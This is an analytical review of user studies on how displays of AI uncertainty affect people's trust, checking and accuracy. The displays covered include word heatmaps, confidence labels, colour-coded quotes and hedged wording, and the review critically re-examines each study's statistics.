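Professional translators who correct machine translations already check everything. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of them edited medical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian or Dutch. The 12 translators for each language were split into four groups of three. One group worked without highlights, and each of the others had a different kind. The first kind was based on the translation model's own uncertainty, and the second on a separate model trained on errors that people had labelled. The third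 marked passages that at least two of three other translators had changed, which is close to edit probability.

Even highlights based on human edits were a poor guide to what another translator would change. Translators working without highlights edited only 18% of the characters that these highlights would have covered in Italian, and 28% in Dutch. The highlights would have covered 55% of the characters the translators edited in Italian, and 40% in Dutch. Highlights based on the model's uncertainty were less accurate on both measures. Translators edited 11% of the characters these would have covered in Italian and 22% in Dutch, and the highlights would have covered 37% of the edited characters in Italian and 31% in Dutch. Translators often change wording as a matter of taste, so these figures aren't error rates.

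None of the highlights consistently made translators faster. To test how thoroughly translators checked the text, the researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators who didn't. This is encouraging, but the test involved few errors and only three translators per condition in each language.

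The highlights also seemed to affect the two language groups in opposite ways. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may be part of the reason. But only three translators per language worked without highlights, so the habits of one or two people could explain much of the difference.

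Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would have missed, although results on the planted errors suggest they had. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some ignored them and checked every sentence, as they would have done anyway. More accurate highlights may not change these opinions, since only one of the six translators who saw highlights based on human edits said they made the work faster and easier.

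## Showing doubt by word, by reasoning step or by whole answer

Car buyers were helped by highlights on single figures, and programmers by highlights on a few characters of code. A designer could instead score each step of an answer's reasoning, or give the whole answer one score. *SpanUQ* argues for finer detail because scores for separate passages show readers what to check, whereas one overall score leaves them to accept or reject everything. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail on hard medical questions. None made people more accurate, and colouring individual words made them agree with the AI more often.

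### Eight medical answers

The 192 participants lived in the United States and had used language models before. Nearly all had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight yes/no questions, such as whether the US drug regulator has approved spironolactone for treating acne (it hasn't). Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, had written in advance. Four of the eight were wrong.

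The wrong answers read as well as the right ones. Regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before they approved it for chronic sinus inflammation, but one answer reversed the order and explained the false order by citing the urgent need for sinus treatments and the strength of the clinical trials. Participants could open links listed under each answer or use a Google search box next to it.

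Everyone saw the same answers, but only three of the four groups of 48 people saw scores. One group saw a heatmap, with each word on a red background that was darker for more doubtful words. They could point at a word to see its exact score, and move a slider to hide the colour on words below a chosen level. Another group saw a diagram with lines joining the answer's main claim to arguments for and against it. The claim and each argument had a score based on percentages the model had stated. The third group saw a single red bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer, which was 87% for the dupilumab answer.

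### How a word gets its score

A language model often builds a word from several tokens. To score the word, the researchers averaged the logarithms of its tokens' generation probabilities and converted the result into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − exp(mean log probability)

For a word split into three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the logarithms are about −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693. Their mean is −0.341, and exp(−0.341) is 0.71, so the score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

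Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more pieces, but it can also hide real doubt. Suppose a model is unsure which drug to name and gives the first of the name's five pieces a probability of 0.3. Once that piece is chosen, the other four each have a probability close to 1. The whole name then gets a doubt score of only 0.21, while a one-piece word with a probability of 0.3 would score 0.70. With the slider at 25%, the drug name would have no colour.

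The scores also depend on what the model has already written. If it has put dupilumab's approvals in the wrong order, a sentence explaining that order may be quite predictable, and would then appear pale even though it rests on a mistake.

### What people did

The table gives estimates from the paper's statistical models, which account for differences between people and between questions. The paper also has a table with slightly different values. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no scores.

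| | No scores | Coloured words | Argument diagram | Single bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Final accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

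Coloured words raised agreement by about the same amount for right answers (5.9 points) as for wrong ones (5.6 points), so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the colours would have raised accuracy by nearly five points, but people would still have caught fewer of its errors than without the colours.

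The diagram and the bar made people less sure of their own answers. This may not be bad, because people who saw no scores rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 while getting about a third of the questions wrong. But being less sure didn't help people find the errors.

People who saw the diagram also checked less often. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Neither the coloured words nor the bar significantly changed how often people checked.

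None of the displays significantly changed how long people took or how they rated the system afterwards, including how well they thought they understood when its answers might be wrong. That last result is disappointing because the scores were meant to help people understand this. The ratings may not reflect some disagreement about the coloured words, which a few participants found useful for deciding what to check and others called "visual noise".

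Villavicencio and colleagues chose their study's sample size to detect a doubling of the odds of a correct answer, which would mean accuracy rising from about 66% to 79%. They could easily have missed a true gain of five percentage points.

The rise in agreement when words were coloured is also uncertain. The researchers measured ten outcomes on each question and compared each of the three displays with answers that showed no scores, which makes 30 comparisons. If the displays had no effect, one or two comparisons would probably still have passed the usual 5% threshold. Six did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain any one result that only just passed. The researchers also assumed in their statistical models that a display has the same effect on every question, which is a strong assumption when only four answers were wrong.

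### Overconfident scores

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that one reason accuracy didn't improve is that models' scores are often overconfident. This is plausible for the coloured words, but it doesn't fit the single bar very well. The bar showed 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% uncertainty for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. Someone who rejected every answer with more than 50% uncertainty would have got five of those seven questions right, while the people who saw the bar got 61.7% of all eight questions right.

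The bar contained useful information, but people didn't use it well. Some participants complained that they didn't know where the scores came from. Others noticed that the scores didn't always match the quality of the answers, as with the 52% on a right answer and the 42% on a wrong one. A label such as "Uncertainty: 87%" is also easy to misread as 87% certain. Misreading would make people accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and the bar group's figures moved in that direction, though not significantly. Participants answered comprehension questions before they started, which should have prevented some of this confusion.

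The researchers' other explanation is that the questions were too hard. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you can't work out the right one. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and being very confident, but got only half the questions right.

### Words without colour

People may agree more with an answer when it has a heatmap because they take the uncoloured words as approved. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level colours give "local reassurance", but they didn't test this.

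Better evidence comes from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, 6 of the 12 false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without warnings, true or false, by about 0.011. When the researchers asked some of the people who had seen warnings what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

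Those effects are small, and headlines without a warning outnumbered those with one by three to one, so the gains and losses in belief almost exactly cancelled. If words in an AI answer worked the same way, colouring fewer than about a quarter of them would raise overall belief in the answer. This may not hold for words, and the size of both effects probably depends on how many items are marked. Still, it shows how a display made only of warnings could raise agreement.

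In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, some false headlines carried a large "FALSE" stamp. People said they would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines when no headlines had stamps. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on headlines that fact-checkers had verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. An AI interface can't get the same benefit by colouring high-probability words green, because nobody has checked those words.

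A highlight meant to show support can create the same problem. With the *HoT* method, a model highlights facts in its answer and the matching facts in the question. *HoT* (2025) acknowledges that this may lead users to accept wrong answers, and suggests making a highlight fainter when a second AI model has less confidence in it. In the researchers' test, the second model gave its lowest rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers, more than twice the share in right answers. But about 86% of the highlights in wrong answers would still look fairly strong.

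### Reading the diagram instead of the sources

The argument diagram, which shows scored arguments for and against a claim, may have replaced outside checking by making readers feel it had already been done. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they hadn't verified answers, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw coloured words. Their reasons included trusting the AI and thinking it had already summarised everything important. But the same model wrote and scored the arguments, so reading them wasn't independent verification.

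The web searches suggest a less worrying interpretation. People who saw the diagram searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. People who saw no scores searched on 34.2% of questions overall, so the diagram seems to have reduced searching mainly where there was no error to find, as a good display should. However, it didn't help people spot errors, since they accepted wrong answers about as often as people without scores did.

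The paper's figures all point to less link clicking with the diagram, but they conflict, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The overall rate with the diagram was 31.8%, but the paper also gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, and an overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both groups. One confidence interval for link clicks extends above 100%. Some of these figures may count clicks rather than the share of questions on which people clicked.

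Some of the lost clicks may not have mattered, since participants reported that some links were broken or irrelevant. Others could have helped participants catch an error. One source listed under the wrong answer about spironolactone was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Anyone who knew that "off-label" means the regulator has not approved the use could have caught the error from the title.

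### Why colours helped car buyers

In the car-search experiments, colouring doubtful figures at least doubled accuracy on the hard question. The medical study can't establish that colouring works for numbers but fails for words, or that word-level detail is too fine.

The study's main limitation is that the scoring method and the visual form changed along with the level of detail. The word scores came from generation probabilities and appeared as a heatmap. The other scores came from the model's own statements and appeared as a diagram or a bar, and the diagram also laid out counterarguments. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and that using one method for all of them would be artificial. That is reasonable for comparing designs that a company might build, but the study can't show which difference caused the results. The heatmap might have raised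 agreement because it worked word by word, because its scores were poor, or because most of it was pale.

The choice of what to mark seems to matter even when the level of detail stays the same. In the study of programmers, both kinds of highlight marked tokens, but people finished faster with the edit highlights.

Four differences between the car and medical experiments could explain much of the contrast.

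| | Car search | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| What had colour | Only figures, in one or two colours | Every word, in shades of red |
| Match between colour and error | Close, because the researchers arranged it | Left to the model's ordinary probabilities |
| Result of checking | The tool usually gave the right figure | Some links were broken, and searches often left people with the wrong answer |
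| Checking without colours | 2 of 19 people asked a meaningful follow-up question | People searched the web on about a third of questions |

What people find when they check is probably most important. A car buyer who asked again about a red figure would usually get the right answer, because Spatharioti and colleagues had supplied the tool with it. Someone who reacted to a dark red word about dupilumab had to find two approval dates and work out which came first. Even perfect colouring might help little if people can't resolve the doubt.

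The colour also has to mark something people can check. A car's cargo space is a single figure, and correcting it changes which car to buy. The error in the dupilumab answer is the claim that one approval came after the other, so a useful warning would cover that whole claim, not just give a score for the word "after". This is a good reason to score claims rather than words in ordinary prose, though the medical study didn't test it, because its diagram scored arguments instead of marking claims in the text.

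The medical displays also had less to improve. In the medical study, people who saw no scores still rejected 48.3% of the wrong answers, while only 26% of car buyers who saw no colours chose correctly on the hard question. Many of the medical participants were already suspicious of AI and said they checked its answers because they knew it makes mistakes. The medical topic and the search box beside each answer may also have encouraged them to check.

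These differences don't explain everything. Similar word colouring made people follow bad advice less often in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Participants also spent longer on the advice, which suggests that the colours made them stop and think. The medical heatmap didn't significantly change how long people took. One possible reason for the different results is that Bo's participants had already given their own answer, so seeing red words in the advice gave them a reason to keep it. In the medical study, people saw the AI's answer first and may not have had an answer of their own to compare it with.

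An experiment would need to hold the scores and colours fixed to isolate the effect of the level of detail. Researchers could score every claim in an answer once, then show some people the claims coloured individually, others the paragraphs coloured by their average score, and others the whole answer in one colour. They could also vary whether a good source was one click away, to test whether the colours fail because people ignore them or because people who check can't find a good source.

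## Confidence labels and colour-coded claims in chatbots: what users trust and prefer

None of the displays in the medical study significantly changed how people rated the system. Other researchers got clearer reactions by mainly measuring opinions, asking people how much they trusted a system, how easy its answer was to check, and which version of a display they would choose.

### Colouring every phrase

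*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees, that compared ways of showing which parts of an answer are doubtful. In the first, participants read an answer to the question "What movies did Beyonce star in and with whom?" next to a Wikipedia extract that the researchers told them to treat as accurate. About half of the answer was wrong. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), quotes the answer, which swapped the release years of two films, called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary, and listed Beyoncé's own character, Foxxy Cleopatra, as a co-star.

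The displays used a factuality score, which here measured how well a part of the answer agreed with the extract, from 0 (red) to 1 (green). The researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand. One display coloured the whole answer by score, one coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and one showed the scores as numbers with coloured underlines. Each had a phrase version and a single-term version. If a phrase contained one wrong word, the phrase version marked the whole phrase, while the term version marked only that word.

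The second experiment used either a medical or a human-resources question. The researchers took a correct answer from a language model, edited errors into it, and scored each part by how close its meaning was to the original. In both experiments, people rated the plain answer first and then all six displays, on scales from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the plain answer, in either direction.

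| | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31* | 3.67* | 4.74* | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22* | 3.38* | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21* | 3.55* | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Every term coloured | 3.62* | 3.34* | 4.72* | 4.23* |
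| Only doubtful terms coloured | 3.49* | 3.18* | 4.88* | 4.44 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54* | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57* |

Colouring every phrase raised trust by 0.68 points in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second. Based on the reported standard errors, these are moderate effects of roughly 0.4 and 0.55 standard deviations.

According to the paper's abstract, people also found answers easier to check with this design. They did in the first experiment, by 0.45 points (p = 0.03), but the 0.22-point difference in the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Even the first result is weak, because it was one of six comparisons with the plain answer. Colouring only the doubtful terms had the clearest advantage in the first experiment (p = 0.003), but it scored below the plain answer in the second (p = 0.07). Do and colleagues suggest that too many marks may have overwhelmed people, since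 the answers in the second experiment had 17 or 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first.

Preferences were more consistent. People in the second experiment ranked all seven versions from best (1) to worst (7). Coloured phrases had an average rank of 2.56, significantly better than every other version. The plain answer averaged 5.14 and terms with numbers 5.16.

Everyone saw the plain answer first, so they had already read the text and could have compared it with the extract before they rated any colours. That may explain some of the rise in trust. But order can't explain why people preferred coloured phrases to numbered terms, because the other displays appeared in random order.

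### Whether higher trust is a success

The colours raised trust even though the answer was still half wrong. That increase is defensible because participants rated their trust in the AI system, and a system that correctly flags its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But in the first experiment, the flags were correct because the researchers had set them by hand. A company could use the same colours to display an inaccurate score, and users without a reliable source beside the answer would struggle to notice.

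Do and colleagues argue that the colours also helped to calibrate trust, bringing it closer to how reliable the system is. People who had rated the plain answer as accurate trusted the system less once they saw the colours, while everyone else trusted it more. However, only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer as accurate. Unusually high or low ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate again, whatever happens in between. No group rated the plain answer twice, so there is no way to separate this drift from an effect of the colours.

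The 2024 paper gives a stronger reason not to treat trust as a stand-in for accuracy. After the colours, the same people saw two versions that linked the answer to the Wikipedia extract, one with reference numbers in the answer and one with the relevant parts of the extract highlighted. Trust was 3.40 with the numbers and 3.23 with the highlights, compared with 2.63 for the plain answer. People ranked both versions above the plain answer even though they found them harder to check (3.81 compared with 4.29, p = 0.03). In the numbered version, the wrong year for *The Fighting Temptations* had two reference numbers after it, one of which pointed to a sentence with the right year. Readers who took the numbers as proof without following them could have become surer of the wrong year.

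Higher trust is more clearly good when the answer itself improves. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 people answer questions after reading AI-written text. Each design either highlighted doubtful content in orange, highlighted well-supported content in blue, removed doubtful content, or made it vaguer. For example, "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" could be cut to "He studied architecture [..]" or made vaguer as "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the system more when it removed doubtful content or made it vaguer than when it used highlights or plain text, and they didn't think the answers were worse.

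Those answers contained fewer false claims, so the extra trust was reasonable. But human annotators had identified the false facts, and the researchers had corrected the vague rewrites by hand. A chatbot that relied on an automatic score would sometimes leave false facts in and delete true ones, which readers could have checked if the chatbot had highlighted them instead.

### What people think "confidence" means

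A chatbot can also show one confidence label for a whole answer, but people disagree about what the label means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 in the United States in March 2025 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. At the time, several of the researchers worked for Meta, which has its own chatbot.

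All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One saw high confidence as proof that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

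These meanings call for different behaviour. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and is labelled "85% confident". If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, there is a 15% risk of at least one error. If it is the share of claims that are right, the answer contains three errors, and the reader should look for them. If it is the share of claims taken from the source, 17 claims come from that source, which may itself be wrong. A reader who thinks the chatbot has verified everything has no reason to check.

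A developer might instead mean that each claim has an 85% chance of being right. If the claims were independent, the chance that all 20 were right would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. They were fairly relaxed about right answers labelled low-confidence, but not about wrong answers labelled high-confidence. One said of a confident mistake, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

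### A survey and a large experiment

In May 2025, the same researchers surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. For health or medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. The figure was 77% for legal matters, 72% for finance, 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. Respondents more often looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

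The experiment, run in June 2025, had 5,151 participants, who were also regular AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

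One group saw the plain answer. Three groups saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a more prominent chat bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Another group saw source icons under the answer, and the last group saw those icons plus wording that expressed confidence or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, then rated the chatbot again.

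The table gives two measures of effect size. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of display explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Rating (1–5) | Effect of display type (partial eta squared) | Largest significant difference between displays (*d*) | Right answers compared with wrong ones (*d*) |
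|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | 0.002 (p = 0.027) | None | 0.16 |
| Enough information to judge accuracy | 0.002 (p = 0.025) | Icons with wording above bubble, 0.14 | About 0.06 |
| Trust, before learning the truth | 0.003 (p = 0.005) | Icons above percentage, 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Overall impression, before | 0.004 (p < 0.001) | Icons above bubble, 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust, after | Not significant (p = 0.115) | None | 1.94 |
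| Overall impression, after | Not significant (p = 0.132) | None | 2.40 |

A few other differences were significant. Participants trusted labels more than percentages (*d* = 0.13). Labels made a better impression than bubbles (*d* = 0.13), and icons made a better impression than percentages (*d* = 0.18). Participants trusted percentages least, even though most of the interviewees had said they preferred them.

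None of these significant differences involved the plain answer. Confidence displays may still affect ratings, because each display's average combines people who saw high confidence with those who saw low confidence, which should push ratings in opposite directions.

The researchers assigned high or low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the displayed confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The effect of displayed confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

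As a rough estimate from these results, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would grow from about 0.15 points to 0.30 if every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label. If the labels matched the answers only 70% of the time, the gap would be about 0.21. People might learn to rely more on a label that kept proving right, but the study couldn't test this because each participant saw only one answer.

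Once people learned whether an answer was right, their ratings depended mostly on that, and the effects of the displays largely vanished. This doesn't count against the displays, because a label that estimates whether an answer is right is no use to someone who already knows. Users who never find out have only their first impression to go on.

Warren and colleagues recommend cautious labels, partly because trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points, compared with 0.41 for low confidence, *d* = 0.11). But those people probably started with more trust, so they didn't necessarily end up with less.

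The source icons made a better impression than percentages or bubbles, much as polished writing can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Nobody could click on the icons in a screenshot, and they appeared under wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Coloured quotes for climate scripts

A display can avoid some of the ambiguity of "confidence" by reporting something narrower, such as whether a quotation appears in its source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested this approach with 26 creative professionals who had worked on climate stories. Participants spent 20 minutes developing script ideas with each of two versions of an AI tool that answered from 162 research documents.

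Both versions quoted the documents and had numbered citation badges. One also underlined the quotes in colours that showed how closely they matched the document, and let people click on them to jump to the passage. The software searched the document for each quote and gave a word-for-word match a score of 1, a looser match between 0.4 and 1, and scattered keywords alone less than 0.4. Scores of at least 0.8 were green, those from 0.4 to 0.8 yellow, and lower ones red.

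The warnings were mostly accurate. The researchers reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 (94%) were incorrect, including 37 that the model had made up. They didn't report a similar review of the green ones. Green also means only that the words are in the document, which may itself be wrong. One participant called the tool's statements about hydrogen misleading, and another complained about outdated sources.

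Trust was 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines and 4.58 without them (p = 0.036). People also hovered over citations far more often with the underlines, 21.35 times on average compared with 3.46. But 525 of the 555 hovers were over the underlined quotes, which weren't interactive in the plain version. The other 30, about 1.2 per person, were over badges, so people used the badges less than they did in the plain version.

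Hovering is also different from checking a source. The paper's abstract lists source views among the increases, but the rise from 1.77 to 2.58 per person could easily be chance (p = 0.256). Only views of under 30 seconds rose significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 (p = 0.04).

The evidence that the colours directed attention is better. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of quote, low-confidence quotes got 3.24 hovers each and high-confidence ones got 0.86 (p = 0.006). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors as a result.

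### What preferences can predict

Preferences are most useful for choosing between displays that give the same information. The IBM employees liked coloured phrases much more than numbered terms, and Warren's interviewees tended to prefer source details that opened inside the answer over those in a pop-up. Designers can use these preferences because people are more likely to keep a display they find readable. The rankings also suggest that users don't dislike every sign of doubt, though companies may have other reasons for leaving such displays out.

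Rankings are less useful for predicting whether people would keep using a display in daily work. The IBM employees had no decision to make and no deadline. People in the car-search experiment did have a choice to make and, if anything, rated the experience slightly lower with colours. The climate writers reported more information overload with the underlines (2.88 out of 7 compared with 2.15), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

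The accuracy of a chatbot's answers may affect whether people return to it much more than its labels do. After participants in the large experiment learned the truth, their willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.58 out of 5 if it had been right and 1.76 if it had been wrong. The type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.396). This finding applies only when users discover the error.

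Preferences can't show whether a display makes people more accurate. *Highlight All the Phrases*, *When Should I Trust This?* and the climate-script study did not count the errors participants caught. *Trust Me on This* (2026) tested how explanations affected trust in answers based on retrieved sources, and found that trust didn't always match answer quality. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

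A modified version of the Beyoncé experiment could directly measure how accurately people judge claims. Researchers could show each person either the plain answer or the coloured one and ask them to mark the claims they thought were false. Some of the colours should be wrong, as they would be in a real product, and some participants should not get the Wikipedia extract. Designers could then see whether the display people ranked first helped participants reject the documentary and the swapped years, or led them to accept a false claim because it was green.

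## Changing the wording: admitted doubt, shorter explanations and a neutral tone

Besides adding colours and labels to an answer, a chatbot can change the wording by admitting doubt, explaining less or dropping a friendly tone. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) was an early test of admitted doubt, using July 2023 answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The study took place that September with 404 participants based in the United States.

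### Admitting doubt in the first person

Each participant answered eight yes/no medical questions and could consult any source. Three groups also saw an answer from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. In another, half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" instead of "Yes" or "No". In the third, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same in all three groups. A fourth group had no AI.

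The table gives estimates from the paper's statistical models. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain answers.

| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
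| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57* |

First-person doubt raised accuracy by about nine points, almost to the level of people who had no AI. Impersonal doubt shifted agreement and accuracy in the same directions as first-person doubt, but neither change was significant. The two kinds of doubt didn't differ significantly on these measures, so the word "I" may not explain the effect.

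A lot of overreliance remained. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, its overall agreement and accuracy figures imply how often people accepted its wrong answers:

wrong answers accepted ≈ agreement − accuracy + 50%

This gives about 67% with plain answers, 60% with impersonal doubt and 52% with first-person doubt. People without AI reached the same wrong answers about 34% of the time, so first-person doubt removed a little under half of the errors the AI seems to have added. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for raw percentages, and the table gives model estimates.

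By the same calculation, people seem to have accepted right answers about as often with first-person doubt (98%) as without it (95%). This is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the doubt gave no clue to which ones were wrong. The most likely explanation is that it led some people to check the answers and find the errors. People reported searching the internet on 27% of questions with first-person doubt and 19% with plain answers, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

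People's own reports of checking may be unreliable here. Those who saw plain answers said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about three-quarters of the questions, but the software recorded clicks on those links for under 3%.

People could still do better with AI than without it. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 89% with plain answers and 81% with no AI.

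*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found much larger effects. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". This was a simulated trivia task that didn't use real model answers, so people had little except the phrase to judge by. In the medical study, a fluent explanation followed the admission of doubt, which may have persuaded many people to rely on the answer anyway.

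### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A product should express doubt when the model is more likely to be wrong, although placing doubt at random is useful in an experiment. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, estimated how much this would help. They showed 301 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person rated 40 answers.

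The researchers compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true".

The calibration gap is how much worse people's confidence matches the model's real accuracy than the model's internal confidence does. To measure the mismatch, the researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and computed

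calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If people are on average 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the error for that group is 0.30. An error of zero means that average confidence matches the share of answers that are right.

The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

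Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 70% of the time, a person who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong.

With the models' default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They also clearly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. In the table, "matched wording" means that the certainty expressed in the explanation ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence.

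| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Calibration gap, before and after | 0.160 → 0.046 | 0.137 → 0.071 | 0.024 → −0.030 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
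| People, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Discrimination gap, before and after | 0.162 → 0.057 | 0.144 → 0.094 | 0.188 → 0.092 |

Matched wording narrowed the discrimination gap by a third to two-thirds. It also narrowed the calibration gap for the two older models. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was already small, and with matched wording people were slightly better calibrated than the model.

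The "after" figures come from a simulation. Participants saw explanations whose wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. This makes the method look better than it is, but probably not by enough to explain the whole improvement. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the calibration error averaged 0.203 across all the cut-offs they tried, both still better than with default explanations.

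Matched wording improved participants' judgments of the AI but didn't change the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could look things up, which may be why admitted doubt raised accuracy there.

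Asking models to explain why they aren't sure, as Steyvers and colleagues did, can also introduce errors, because the models have to come up with reasons. GPT-3.5, for example, correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. But in its short, unsure explanation, it argued that the velocities might differ and chose a wrong option. It is safer to have the model rewrite its normal explanation in less certain language. The researchers tested this with 81 more people, and it narrowed both gaps about as well.

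### Cutting the explanation

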